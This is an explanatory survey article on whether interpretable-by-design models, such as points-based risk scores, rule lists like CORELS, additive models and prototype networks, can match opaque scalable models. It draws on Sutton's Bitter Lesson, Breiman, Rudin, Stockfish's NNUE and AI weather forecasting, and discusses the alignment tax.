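# Can AI Models That Are Transparent by Design Compete with Opaque Models That Scale?

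## What it means for a model to be transparent by design

An AI model is transparent by design when its builders restrict its form in advance so that people can read how it computes its output. A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow its computation from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large neural networks are the standard example. Over the past few decades, opaque models have repeatedly replaced transparent ones, yet some plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on models that people can read. Whether those plans are realistic depends on why transparent models were replaced and whether those reasons still hold.

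Most of the evidence comes from four families of model. Expert systems reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. They began at Stanford in the 1960s and boomed commercially in the 1980s. Bayesian networks are graphs in which each variable has a stated probability given its direct causes or parents. The computer scientist Judea Pearl named them in 1985. Generalized additive models (GAMs) add up one learned curve per input. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 1986 proposal by the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. Probabilistic programs describe in code how random processes could have produced the data. They go back at least to BUGS, a project that statisticians in Cambridge started in 1989.

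### A model that fits on an index card

A points-based risk score is simpler than any of these and shows what it means to read a model. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe such scores as linear models that let people estimate a risk by adding and subtracting a few small numbers. Doctors use one called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% for a patient with no points to 18.2% for a patient with all six.

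*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a smaller score, learned from data on 961 patients who had a breast lesion biopsied. The score uses three yes-or-no inputs to estimate the probability that a lesion is malignant.

| Input | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 |

| Score | −5 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
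|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 8.2% | 20.1% | 26.2% | 50.0% | 58.5% | 66.6% | 84.9% |

A 67-year-old woman whose lesion has an irregular shape and no circumscribed margin scores 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 points, which the table converts to a risk of 84.9%. If she were 52 with the same lesion, she would score 4 points, for a risk of 66.6%. If she were 67 and the margin were circumscribed, she would score 4 − 5 + 3 = 2 points, for a risk of 50.0%.

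The conversion table comes from a logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. For a score s, the risks above fit the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−0.345 × (s − 2))). Each point therefore multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.41, and the three points for age multiply them by about 2.8 for every patient. The increase in percentage points varies by patient. It is 18 for the woman above and 24 for a patient whose irregular lesion has a circumscribed margin (26.2% to 50.0%). A doctor can work this out on paper and can see what the score leaves out, such as family history.

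Now suppose that a small neural network with ten hidden units makes the same prediction from the same three inputs. Each hidden unit combines age with shape and margin and applies a nonlinear function, and the output unit then combines the ten results. None of the network's 51 parameters is the effect of age. Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of patient, so anyone could run the network on all eight and write down the answers. But the full dataset has 14 yes-or-no inputs, which allow up to 16,384 combinations, and a network that works from the mammogram itself has far too many possible inputs to list. Changing one thing in an image and rerunning the network gives the effect for that image, but the effect may be different for the next.

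### Reading a model and explaining one afterwards

The usual response to this problem is to train the opaque model anyway and look for an explanation later, using methods called post-hoc interpretability. For instance, a hospital could train a network on mammograms and then fit a points score that imitates the network's answers. The resulting card might look just like the one above, but the patient's risk estimate would still come from the network. The card would be a second model that agrees with the network most of the time.

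Gao and colleagues propose a test to distinguish the two cases. A model is intrinsically interpretable (their term for transparent by design) if its readable parts are used to compute the output, so that changing them changes the output. Changing the +3 for age to +1 on the original card changes the predicted risk for every patient aged 60 or over, while the same edit to the imitation card has no effect on any patient's predicted risk.

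Many post-hoc methods now look inside the network rather than just imitating it, but their explanations may still not match its computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can get firmer evidence by altering internal components and watching the output, but Gao and colleagues find the results so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an account of the model's overall behavior.

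Post-hoc methods do have one large attraction, which Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*: they don't reduce the model's predictive performance. Lipton adds that people explain their own decisions in much the same way. How someone makes a decision may be quite separate from how they later explain it, and we rely on such explanations all the time.

### Lipton's three levels of transparency

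"Transparent" is itself a loose word, and Lipton's paper is best known for splitting it into three properties.

- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
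- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the learning procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Nobody can offer a comparable guarantee for modern deep learning.

The breast-lesion card is both simulatable and decomposable, but a model can have one property without the other. If the card had 5,000 lines, it would still be decomposable, because each line would have a meaning, but it would not be simulatable, because no one could hold it all in mind. If it had only three lines, labeled "component 1", "component 2" and "component 3", as happens when engineers compress or anonymize their data, anyone could do the sum without knowing what it was about. For this reason, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree could be less transparent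 than a compact neural network.

Different methods can produce the same kind of card, and a doctor could not tell from the card which method was used. A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS2, so it has no learning algorithm to understand. Ustun and Rudin's method can certify that no other score within the same constraints fits the training data better. Liu and colleagues use a faster search that provides no such certificate, although they prove a limit on how much rounding to whole numbers can worsen the fit.

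*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the properties as nested rather than independent, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The card with anonymous components looks like a counterexample, unless "simulating" a model includes knowing what its inputs mean. Some of the disagreement is over definitions. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, whereas Lipton applied the term to the training process. Taken literally, the newer definition comes close to including any neural network whose weights are public. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), Merry, Riddle and Warren conclude that the field still has no consistent definition or test of inherent explainability and often relies on "we know it when we see it".

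Readable parts can also mislead. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination is easy to read but may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. *GFGE* (2026), an attempt to unify the terminology, treats interpretability as a capacity that does not guarantee causal validity or any benefit to the user.

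### Why opaque models scale

A neural network is scalable because engineers can enlarge it, give it more data and train it for longer without deciding what the added parts should mean. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or training compute grows. In the best-known early fits, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), doubling a language model's parameters reduced its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, by only about 5%. On the same formula, halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. But the trend held over several orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions, however, that the slope of the trend differs between experimental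 regimes and that no theorem supports it.

Very large models can't be simulatable, more or less by definition, because a person can only step through so many lines. They could still be decomposable in principle, with billions of parts and a meaning for each. Most current attempts at transparent language models aim for something like this, for example by using a concept bottleneck, a layer that forces predictions through variables with human-readable names.

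### Four ways to lose, and the alignment tax

An opaque model may replace a transparent one because it is better in any of four respects, and only some of these count against transparency itself.

A transparent model can make more errors than an opaque one on the same task, and it can take longer to build. Finding the best whole-number points for a risk score is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. When Liu and colleagues tested Ustun and Rudin's method, it often ran past a 15-minute limit. Their own search took under five minutes, so better methods can shorten the building time.

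Models also differ in breadth. A model may do well on the task it was built for but be useless for others. Gao and colleagues judge that linear and additive models were never expressive enough for complex language tasks, however well they did on other tasks.

Finally, a transparent model can match an opaque one in accuracy and still not be adopted. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 factors. A list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offenses, predicts about as accurately, yet the courts kept buying proprietary tools, and Rudin sees no obvious way for a company to make money from three rules. Transparency can also help adoption. Ustun and Rudin attribute the wide use of risk scores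 largely to how easy they are to use and understand.

The cost of transparency is the accuracy, compute, labor or breadth that developers give up by insisting on a readable model. It is related to what writers on AI safety call the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines this as the extra cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This cost can be developer time, compute or lost performance as well as money. The earliest use cited in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the point where alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. For cases in between, Christiano distinguishes between persuading developers to pay the tax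 and doing research that lowers it. If a safety plan relies on transparent design, the cost of transparency is part of its alignment tax.

### Where the main views part

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run, and that building in human understanding helps at first but later hinders progress. Rudin argues that a transparent model need not be less accurate when the input features are already meaningful. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites the view that safety-related applications need transparent solutions that experts can validate, even when a black box performs very well on the available data.

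Sutton and Rudin disagree less directly than they seem to, because Sutton draws on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, while Rudin draws mostly on criminal justice, healthcare, credit and the power grid. Each could be right about those cases, and the dispute would then have to be settled on other tasks, above all language. There they disagree about whether the penalty for transparency grows with scale. Sutton's argument suggests that it should, while Madsen and colleagues report a small, fixed penalty across a thousandfold range of compute.

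The safety view uses a different standard from Sutton's and Rudin's. Sutton judges methods by performance, and Rudin largely accepts that standard but disputes which methods perform best. Someone who wants transparency for safety can concede a loss of accuracy and still argue that nobody should deploy a powerful system they cannot check. They then have to explain why developers would accept the alignment tax while their competitors do not.

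## The case that general learning methods overtake transparent ones

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), published *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019, an essay of about a thousand words assessing 70 years of AI research. It never mentions transparency, so anyone using it to argue against transparent models has to add a premise.

### Why built-in knowledge stops paying

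Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. Yet Sutton thinks most researchers have worked as if the amount of computation were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program.

The essay then makes four historical observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

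Sutton gives two reasons why even correct knowledge can hold a program back. First, researchers have limited time and become committed to an approach. Second, hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a method, and complicated methods are harder to speed up with more computation.

Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997, a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed 20 years later, when programs also used self-play, learning to judge positions from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods called hidden Markov models beat entries that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks made obsolete the early programs written to look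 for edges and simple shapes.

Not all of these winners were opaque. A hidden Markov model is a simple relative of a Bayesian network, a chain of states with a stated probability for each step. The 1997 chess program used little learning. In both cases computation beat expertise, but neither is much evidence about whether people could read the result.

### The premise that Sutton's argument needs

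A readable model can also be learned. In the breast-lesion score described earlier, an algorithm rather than a doctor chose the points, such as three for age, from patient data. Concluding that readable models lose because hand-built knowledge loses therefore requires a further premise, that insisting on a readable model lowers accuracy on hard tasks and that this loss does not shrink as data and computation grow.

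Sutton offers some support for this. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. If good predictions depend on endless detail, then a model that captures the detail will be too long to read, whether a person or a learning algorithm wrote it. But this rules out only what Lipton calls simulatability, and each part of the model could still have a meaning.

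Leo Breiman stated the premise more directly 18 years earlier, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes that a particular random process generated the data, such as a linear formula plus noise, and estimates the numbers in it. The other treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman thought statisticians' almost exclusive commitment to the first culture had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

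Breiman also argued that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. An algorithm learns both from the same data, so this comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model readable, which Sutton's examples do not. To people who wanted readable models anyway, Breiman replied that the goal is accurate information. A simple model that predicts badly may give a clear but wrong account of what it models.

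But a single tree is only one kind of readable model, and Breiman's grades can't show that every other kind would do as badly. Rudin's argument relies largely on better readable models.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) drew on their work at Google to make a related argument, that researchers should gather more data rather than make their models more elaborate. They opposed the semantic web, a plan to label web pages with their meaning, because labeling costs too much and a program could learn the meanings instead. They also preferred nonparametric models, which grow with the data, to models that summarize it in a fixed set of numbers. In a post announcing the article on Google's research blog, Pereira (2009) wrote that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were to write elegant theories.

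Here the opacity comes from the model's size, unlike in Breiman's account, and the model's form may be quite simple. A person could read any single entry in a table of a billion phrase counts, but not the whole table.

Sutton is unsure whether large language models support his argument, although they seem to support both his and the Google researchers'. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. That would not help transparency much, because those systems would be just as hard to interpret.

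### Chess: a formula against a network

Stockfish, a free chess engine, is a better test of readability than the 1997 match, because its developers kept the search and replaced the part that judges positions. The engine looks ahead through possible moves and scores each resulting position. Until 2020 the score came from a formula made up of chess concepts. Experts wrote the terms, and the project tuned them over huge numbers of test games. The formula was far too long to work through by hand, but a strong player could understand what each term was for.

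On August 6, 2020, the developers added a neural network that computes the same number from basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand. They had trained it on evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports the results of two tests of the network against the formula.

| Time per player | Processor threads | Games | Network won | Formula won | Drawn | Network's Elo gain |
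|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 (±2.1) |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 (±2.0) |

Elo is a rating scale on which a 93-point lead means an expected score of about 63%, counting a draw as half a win. In the second test, both versions had roughly 16 times as much computation. The network's Elo lead over the formula stayed about the same, while its share of the decisive games rose from 74% to 83%.

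The network also won while searching less. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that it searched more than 50 million positions per second, half as many as the older version. The network's learned judgment was good enough to make up for the reduced search, whereas in 1997 more search had beaten better judgment.

The formula remained useful for a while. Later in August 2020, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the project, the developers made a hybrid that used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the faster formula otherwise. This gained another 20 Elo. But the network kept improving. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the formula, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. At that gap, the formula would score about 19% against the network.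 Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, gained up to 27 Elo over its predecessor, but that figure covers every change in the release, not just the deletion. The release also added a second network to judge easily decided positions quickly, a job similar to the formula's last one.

This fits Sutton's sequence almost exactly, including the stage where built-in knowledge still helps. It is weaker evidence for Breiman's premise, because nobody tried using the same data to learn a new readable formula.

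### Two objections: chips and human ingenuity

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) casts doubt on histories like these. Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had worked out much of what deep neural networks require by the end of the 1980s, but the networks took off only after people began running them on graphics chips designed for video games. These chips are very good at multiplying matrices but much less useful for programs that branch through thousands of rules. So some readable models may have lost partly because no one sold chips that suited them.

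Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, still ran on ordinary processors, so Stockfish is not a good example for Hooker's argument. But the designers had to work to make the network suit those processors. A typical chess move changes only a few inputs, so they built a network that updates only the parts those inputs affect.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks might say that design relies on human knowledge. In *A Better Lesson*, published about a week after Sutton's essay, he granted that Sutton had many good examples but objected that people had moved their ingenuity elsewhere, such as into designing image-recognition networks that can recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Sutton himself concedes that modern vision networks still build in convolution (applying the same filter across the whole image) and certain invariances.

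Brooks has a point about the history, but it does little to support the case for transparent models. People can put a lot of thought into designing a model and still be unable to interpret it. Knowing that a network uses convolution, for example, does not help anyone work out why it mistook a particular stop sign for something else.

Hooker's objection matters more here because it limits what we can conclude from past results. A method that lost because it did not fit the chips of its day might do better on others. Sutton could reply that his lesson is to make good use of the available computation. That is fair advice to researchers, but it is too strong as a claim about what readable models could ever do.

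### Hurricanes: equations against a network

Weather forecasting is a harder test for Sutton's view, because the human knowledge here is physics. A traditional model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, one time step after another. Every variable and equation has a meaning, even though there are far too many calculations for a person to do.

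Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a forecasting neural network trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, it gained an average of more than 24 hours of lead time over other top models. Its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier two-day ones, an improvement the company equates to roughly a decade of normal progress. Those three-day forecasts were off by around 100 km in a storm's position and 11 knots in its wind speed.

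In the supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (*Nature*, August 2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that one of their network's advantages over some physics models has nothing to do with learning. They average many forecasts from the network, which cancels out noise, and compare the average with single forecasts from those models. The comparison with ENS, the leading European physics model, avoids this problem because ENS also produces many forecasts to average.

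The results have held up in live use. TechSpot's *Google AI weather model outperforming US supercomputer forecasts* (2025) reported that DeepMind's model decisively beat traditional physics-based models in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. According to Google DeepMind, the model also helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. DeepMind and the Center kept working together in 2026, when DeepMind raised the number of forecasts for each storm from 50 to 1,000 to capture rare events like Melissa.

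The network has predicted the weather more accurately than models based on physical equations, but it still depends on such models. Alet and colleagues trained it mostly on a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting center made by combining observations with its own equation-based model. Each new forecast also starts from the center's estimate of the current atmosphere, which relies on the equations too.

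The network's inputs and outputs also have ordinary names, such as temperature, humidity and wind, and only the steps in between are opaque. The network works on a 28 km grid, which DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than those of traditional models. Forecasters had believed that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail, and DeepMind calls the reason for the network's accuracy at this resolution an open research question. With a physics model, scientists could at least have checked which equations were responsible.

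### How much of the credit belongs to computation

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). This gives reason to doubt that "more compute wins", as people sometimes shorten Sutton's lesson. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest may have used more, as a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong points out. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

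The term "algorithmic progress" commonly covers anything that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, including better data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model designs by training small language models on different combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. This seems to support the Google researchers of 2009, but Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They think better designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all.

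This is hard to reconcile with crediting compute alone, and fits better with Sutton's claim that the winning methods are general ones that make use of computation. People had to invent those methods, but a better training procedure is an idea about how to learn and contains no facts about grammar or chess.

Better algorithms could be good or bad for readable models, depending on whether those models can use them too. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year. A readable model that could use the same improvements, but always needed three times as much compute as an opaque one, would stay one year behind.

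Transparent models may not be able to keep up with opaque ones as both scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates of how much compute the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves compared with the LSTM, an older network. The saving is about 6-fold at 10^15 operations, 28-fold at 10^17 and, by extrapolation, about 91-fold at the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. If making a model transparent rules out an improvement like this one, transparent models will fall further behind with every increase in scale.

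### What the view predicts

Sutton's argument and Breiman's premise together imply predictions about the evidence in the rest of this history, and some of those predictions could be wrong.

| Evidence | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, such as XCON (for configuring computers) and MYCIN (for diagnosing infections) | Early success, then stalled progress as the rules pile up | Users abandoned systems that still performed well |
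| Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs | Losses wherever inference gains little from cheaper computation | They lost ground even where inference scaled well |
| Additive models on tabular data | An accuracy gap that widens as the tables grow | Equal accuracy on large tables |
| Transparent language models | A penalty that grows with scale | A constant penalty, such as Madsen and colleagues report |
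| Studies of human understanding | Models accurate enough for hard tasks are too big for people to grasp | People reliably find errors in large readable models |
| Safety designs that require transparency | Developers drop the requirement when an opaque rival performs better | Developers keep accepting a real loss of performance |

Sutton's and Breiman's arguments for this view have different implications for whether opaque models can write good transparent ones. Sutton objects to building human discoveries into models, but a readable program that a neural network found through search would contain none, so his argument gives no reason to expect it to fail. If Breiman's premise is right, though, the program should be less accurate on a hard task than the network that wrote it, because it would still have to be simple enough to read.

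## The case that transparent models need not be less accurate

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's B for decision trees was a grade for only one program, CART. CART, which Breiman helped publish in 1984, grows a tree one split at a time and never checks whether a different tree would do better overall. Breiman assumed that if CART could not find a good tree, none existed. Newer programs search for the best small tree directly and can find accurate ones in seconds or minutes.

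Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She limits her claim to data with meaningful inputs, such as age or missed payments. She finds that once analysts have prepared such data properly, neural networks and random forests often do no better than rule lists or linear models. She calls the general trade-off a myth and criticizes a 2016 DARPA chart that depicts it without data or axis units.

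### Why reading a model can make it more accurate

Rudin came to this view through a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and cable data from the late 19th century. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came after the team showed readable models to power engineers, whose comments helped it find problems in the data. Once the team had corrected the problems and retrained the models, the most accurate were small ones with meaningful inputs.

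Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this effect because they hold the data fixed. But the project had no control group, and a team with an opaque model might have cleaned up the same data by studying the model's mistakes with post-hoc methods.

Rudin doubts that post-hoc explanations of opaque models are reliable. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which.

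An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting rearrest, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so a model that uses race could approximate COMPAS scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not use race.

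### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known evidence for Rudin's view comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict yes.
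- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest total of training error plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty used in the researchers' comparison with COMPAS, an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. CORELS calculates the lowest total that any extension of a partial list could reach, and drops the partial list if it has already found a list with a lower total. It can therefore prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total.

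The researchers tested CORELS on 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. They split the records into ten parts, and each part served once as the test set for lists learned from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average (standard deviation 1.8 points). COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time (standard deviation 1.9 points), counting its medium and high scores as a yes.

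This shows that COMPAS's many extra inputs did not make it more accurate here. It is weaker evidence about opaque machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues also tried random forests and other learned models, and found no significant differences in accuracy. But these models had only 13 yes-or-no inputs, which left few additional patterns for a complex model to find.

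The short list also helps with the dispute about race. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The list doesn't use race, so people can see that age and prior offenses are enough to produce this gap. On average, Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes (4.4 versus 2.6). People can still argue about whether a court should use such a list, but they can all see its rules.

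Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models*, Rudin calculates that if clerks enter 137 COMPAS factors by hand and get 1% of them wrong, about 75% of surveys will contain at least one mistake. She cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition with data on about 10,000 loan applicants. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model. It groups 23 factors into ten scores, one for each aspect of a person's credit history, and combines these into an estimate of the applicant's risk of default.

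According to Rudin, this model was 73.8% accurate and had an AUC of 0.806. The best black boxes reached about 73% and 0.80. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller results, including the spread across ten test sets.

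| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (Rudin's team) | Readable | 73.8% (±2.0) | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Readable | 73.1% (±2.3) | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | Opaque | 72.7% (±2.3) | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | Opaque | 72.3% (±2.4) | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | Opaque | 72.2% (±2.2) | 0.792 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 69.7% (±1.7) | 0.757 |

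Apart from the random forest, the models performed too similarly to rank with confidence. That is enough to support Rudin's argument, which only requires that the readable model be no worse. Logistic regression did as well as any other model, so extra complexity may not help on this dataset.

A similar result had appeared much earlier in credit scoring. In a published comment on Breiman's 2001 paper, Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) described a readable scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says such results are the norm.

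Some recent results are less favorable, and comparing accuracy alone can understate the difference in the cost of errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that settles 93.5% of cases with readable rules. Its accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points below that of XGBoost, an opaque model made of many decision trees, but its average decision cost was 9.1% higher.

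*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) presents a compact model that was nearly as accurate as the strongest models it was compared with. The only one with a statistically significant lead was itself an additive model, with many more parts. In that test, limiting the model's size reduced accuracy more clearly than keeping it readable did.

### The Rashomon set

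Rudin's explanation for results like these starts from an observation of Breiman's. He noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

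Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average loss on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a small margin. If the loss is the error rate, the best model gets 30% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, then the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that gets at most 31% wrong.

The argument is that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 mostly complex models are good, and that 526 of the 100,000 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample, there would be a better than 99% chance that at least one of them was good. If only 0.1% of the 100,000 were good, it would take 5,156 simple models to get the same chance.

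Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, so their main theorem relies on two other conditions. First, every good complex model must have a simple model within some distance δ of it. Second, the loss must be smooth, meaning that two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most K × δ, for some constant K. Under these conditions, if the Rashomon set can hold several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model.

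This result depends mainly on the closeness condition. If the best complex model has a simple neighbor at distance δ, that neighbor's loss is within K × δ of the complex model's loss, even if there are few other good models. A large Rashomon set gives people more simple models to choose from, but it can't by itself bring simple models close to complex ones. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest trying several kinds of algorithm first, because in their experiments similar performance across algorithms was associated with a large Rashomon set.

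### When the argument fails

Large Rashomon sets may be common because of noise, which here means that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noise makes it easier for a complex model to fit accidents in the training data, which leads analysts to switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models perform close to the best.

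The argument fails when there is no noise and the rule behind the outcomes is complicated. Rudin and colleagues point out that the Rashomon set can then be extremely small. For the same reason, imitating an opaque model is harder than replacing it. The imitation has to reproduce one complicated function exactly, while a replacement only has to predict noisy outcomes about as well as the opaque model does.

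Noise may also matter less as datasets grow, because with enough records a complex model can average it out and learn fine patterns that a short list of rules can't express. The Florida and FICO datasets each had 10,000 people or fewer, so they provide little evidence about what happens with millions.

Rudin now limits her claim to noisy problems. She grants that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language, which she classes as non-noisy because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That classification is doubtful for language, since language models learn by predicting the next word, and many different words can follow the same text. Opaque networks still perform best there. They also forecast hurricanes better than the physics models do, even though the outcome is far from certain.

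Her earlier criterion, meaningful inputs, fits these cases better. A court can learn something from age alone, but a single pixel, a moment of sound or the temperature at one point on a weather grid carries very little information by itself. The useful information is in combinations of such inputs, which a person or a model has to find.

### Prototype networks for images

Rudin's group has tried to build readable models for images too. Its prototype networks start with an ordinary deep network and add a layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, for example, the network might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples, then add up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are part of the computation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that the networks were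 about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from, though harder to train.

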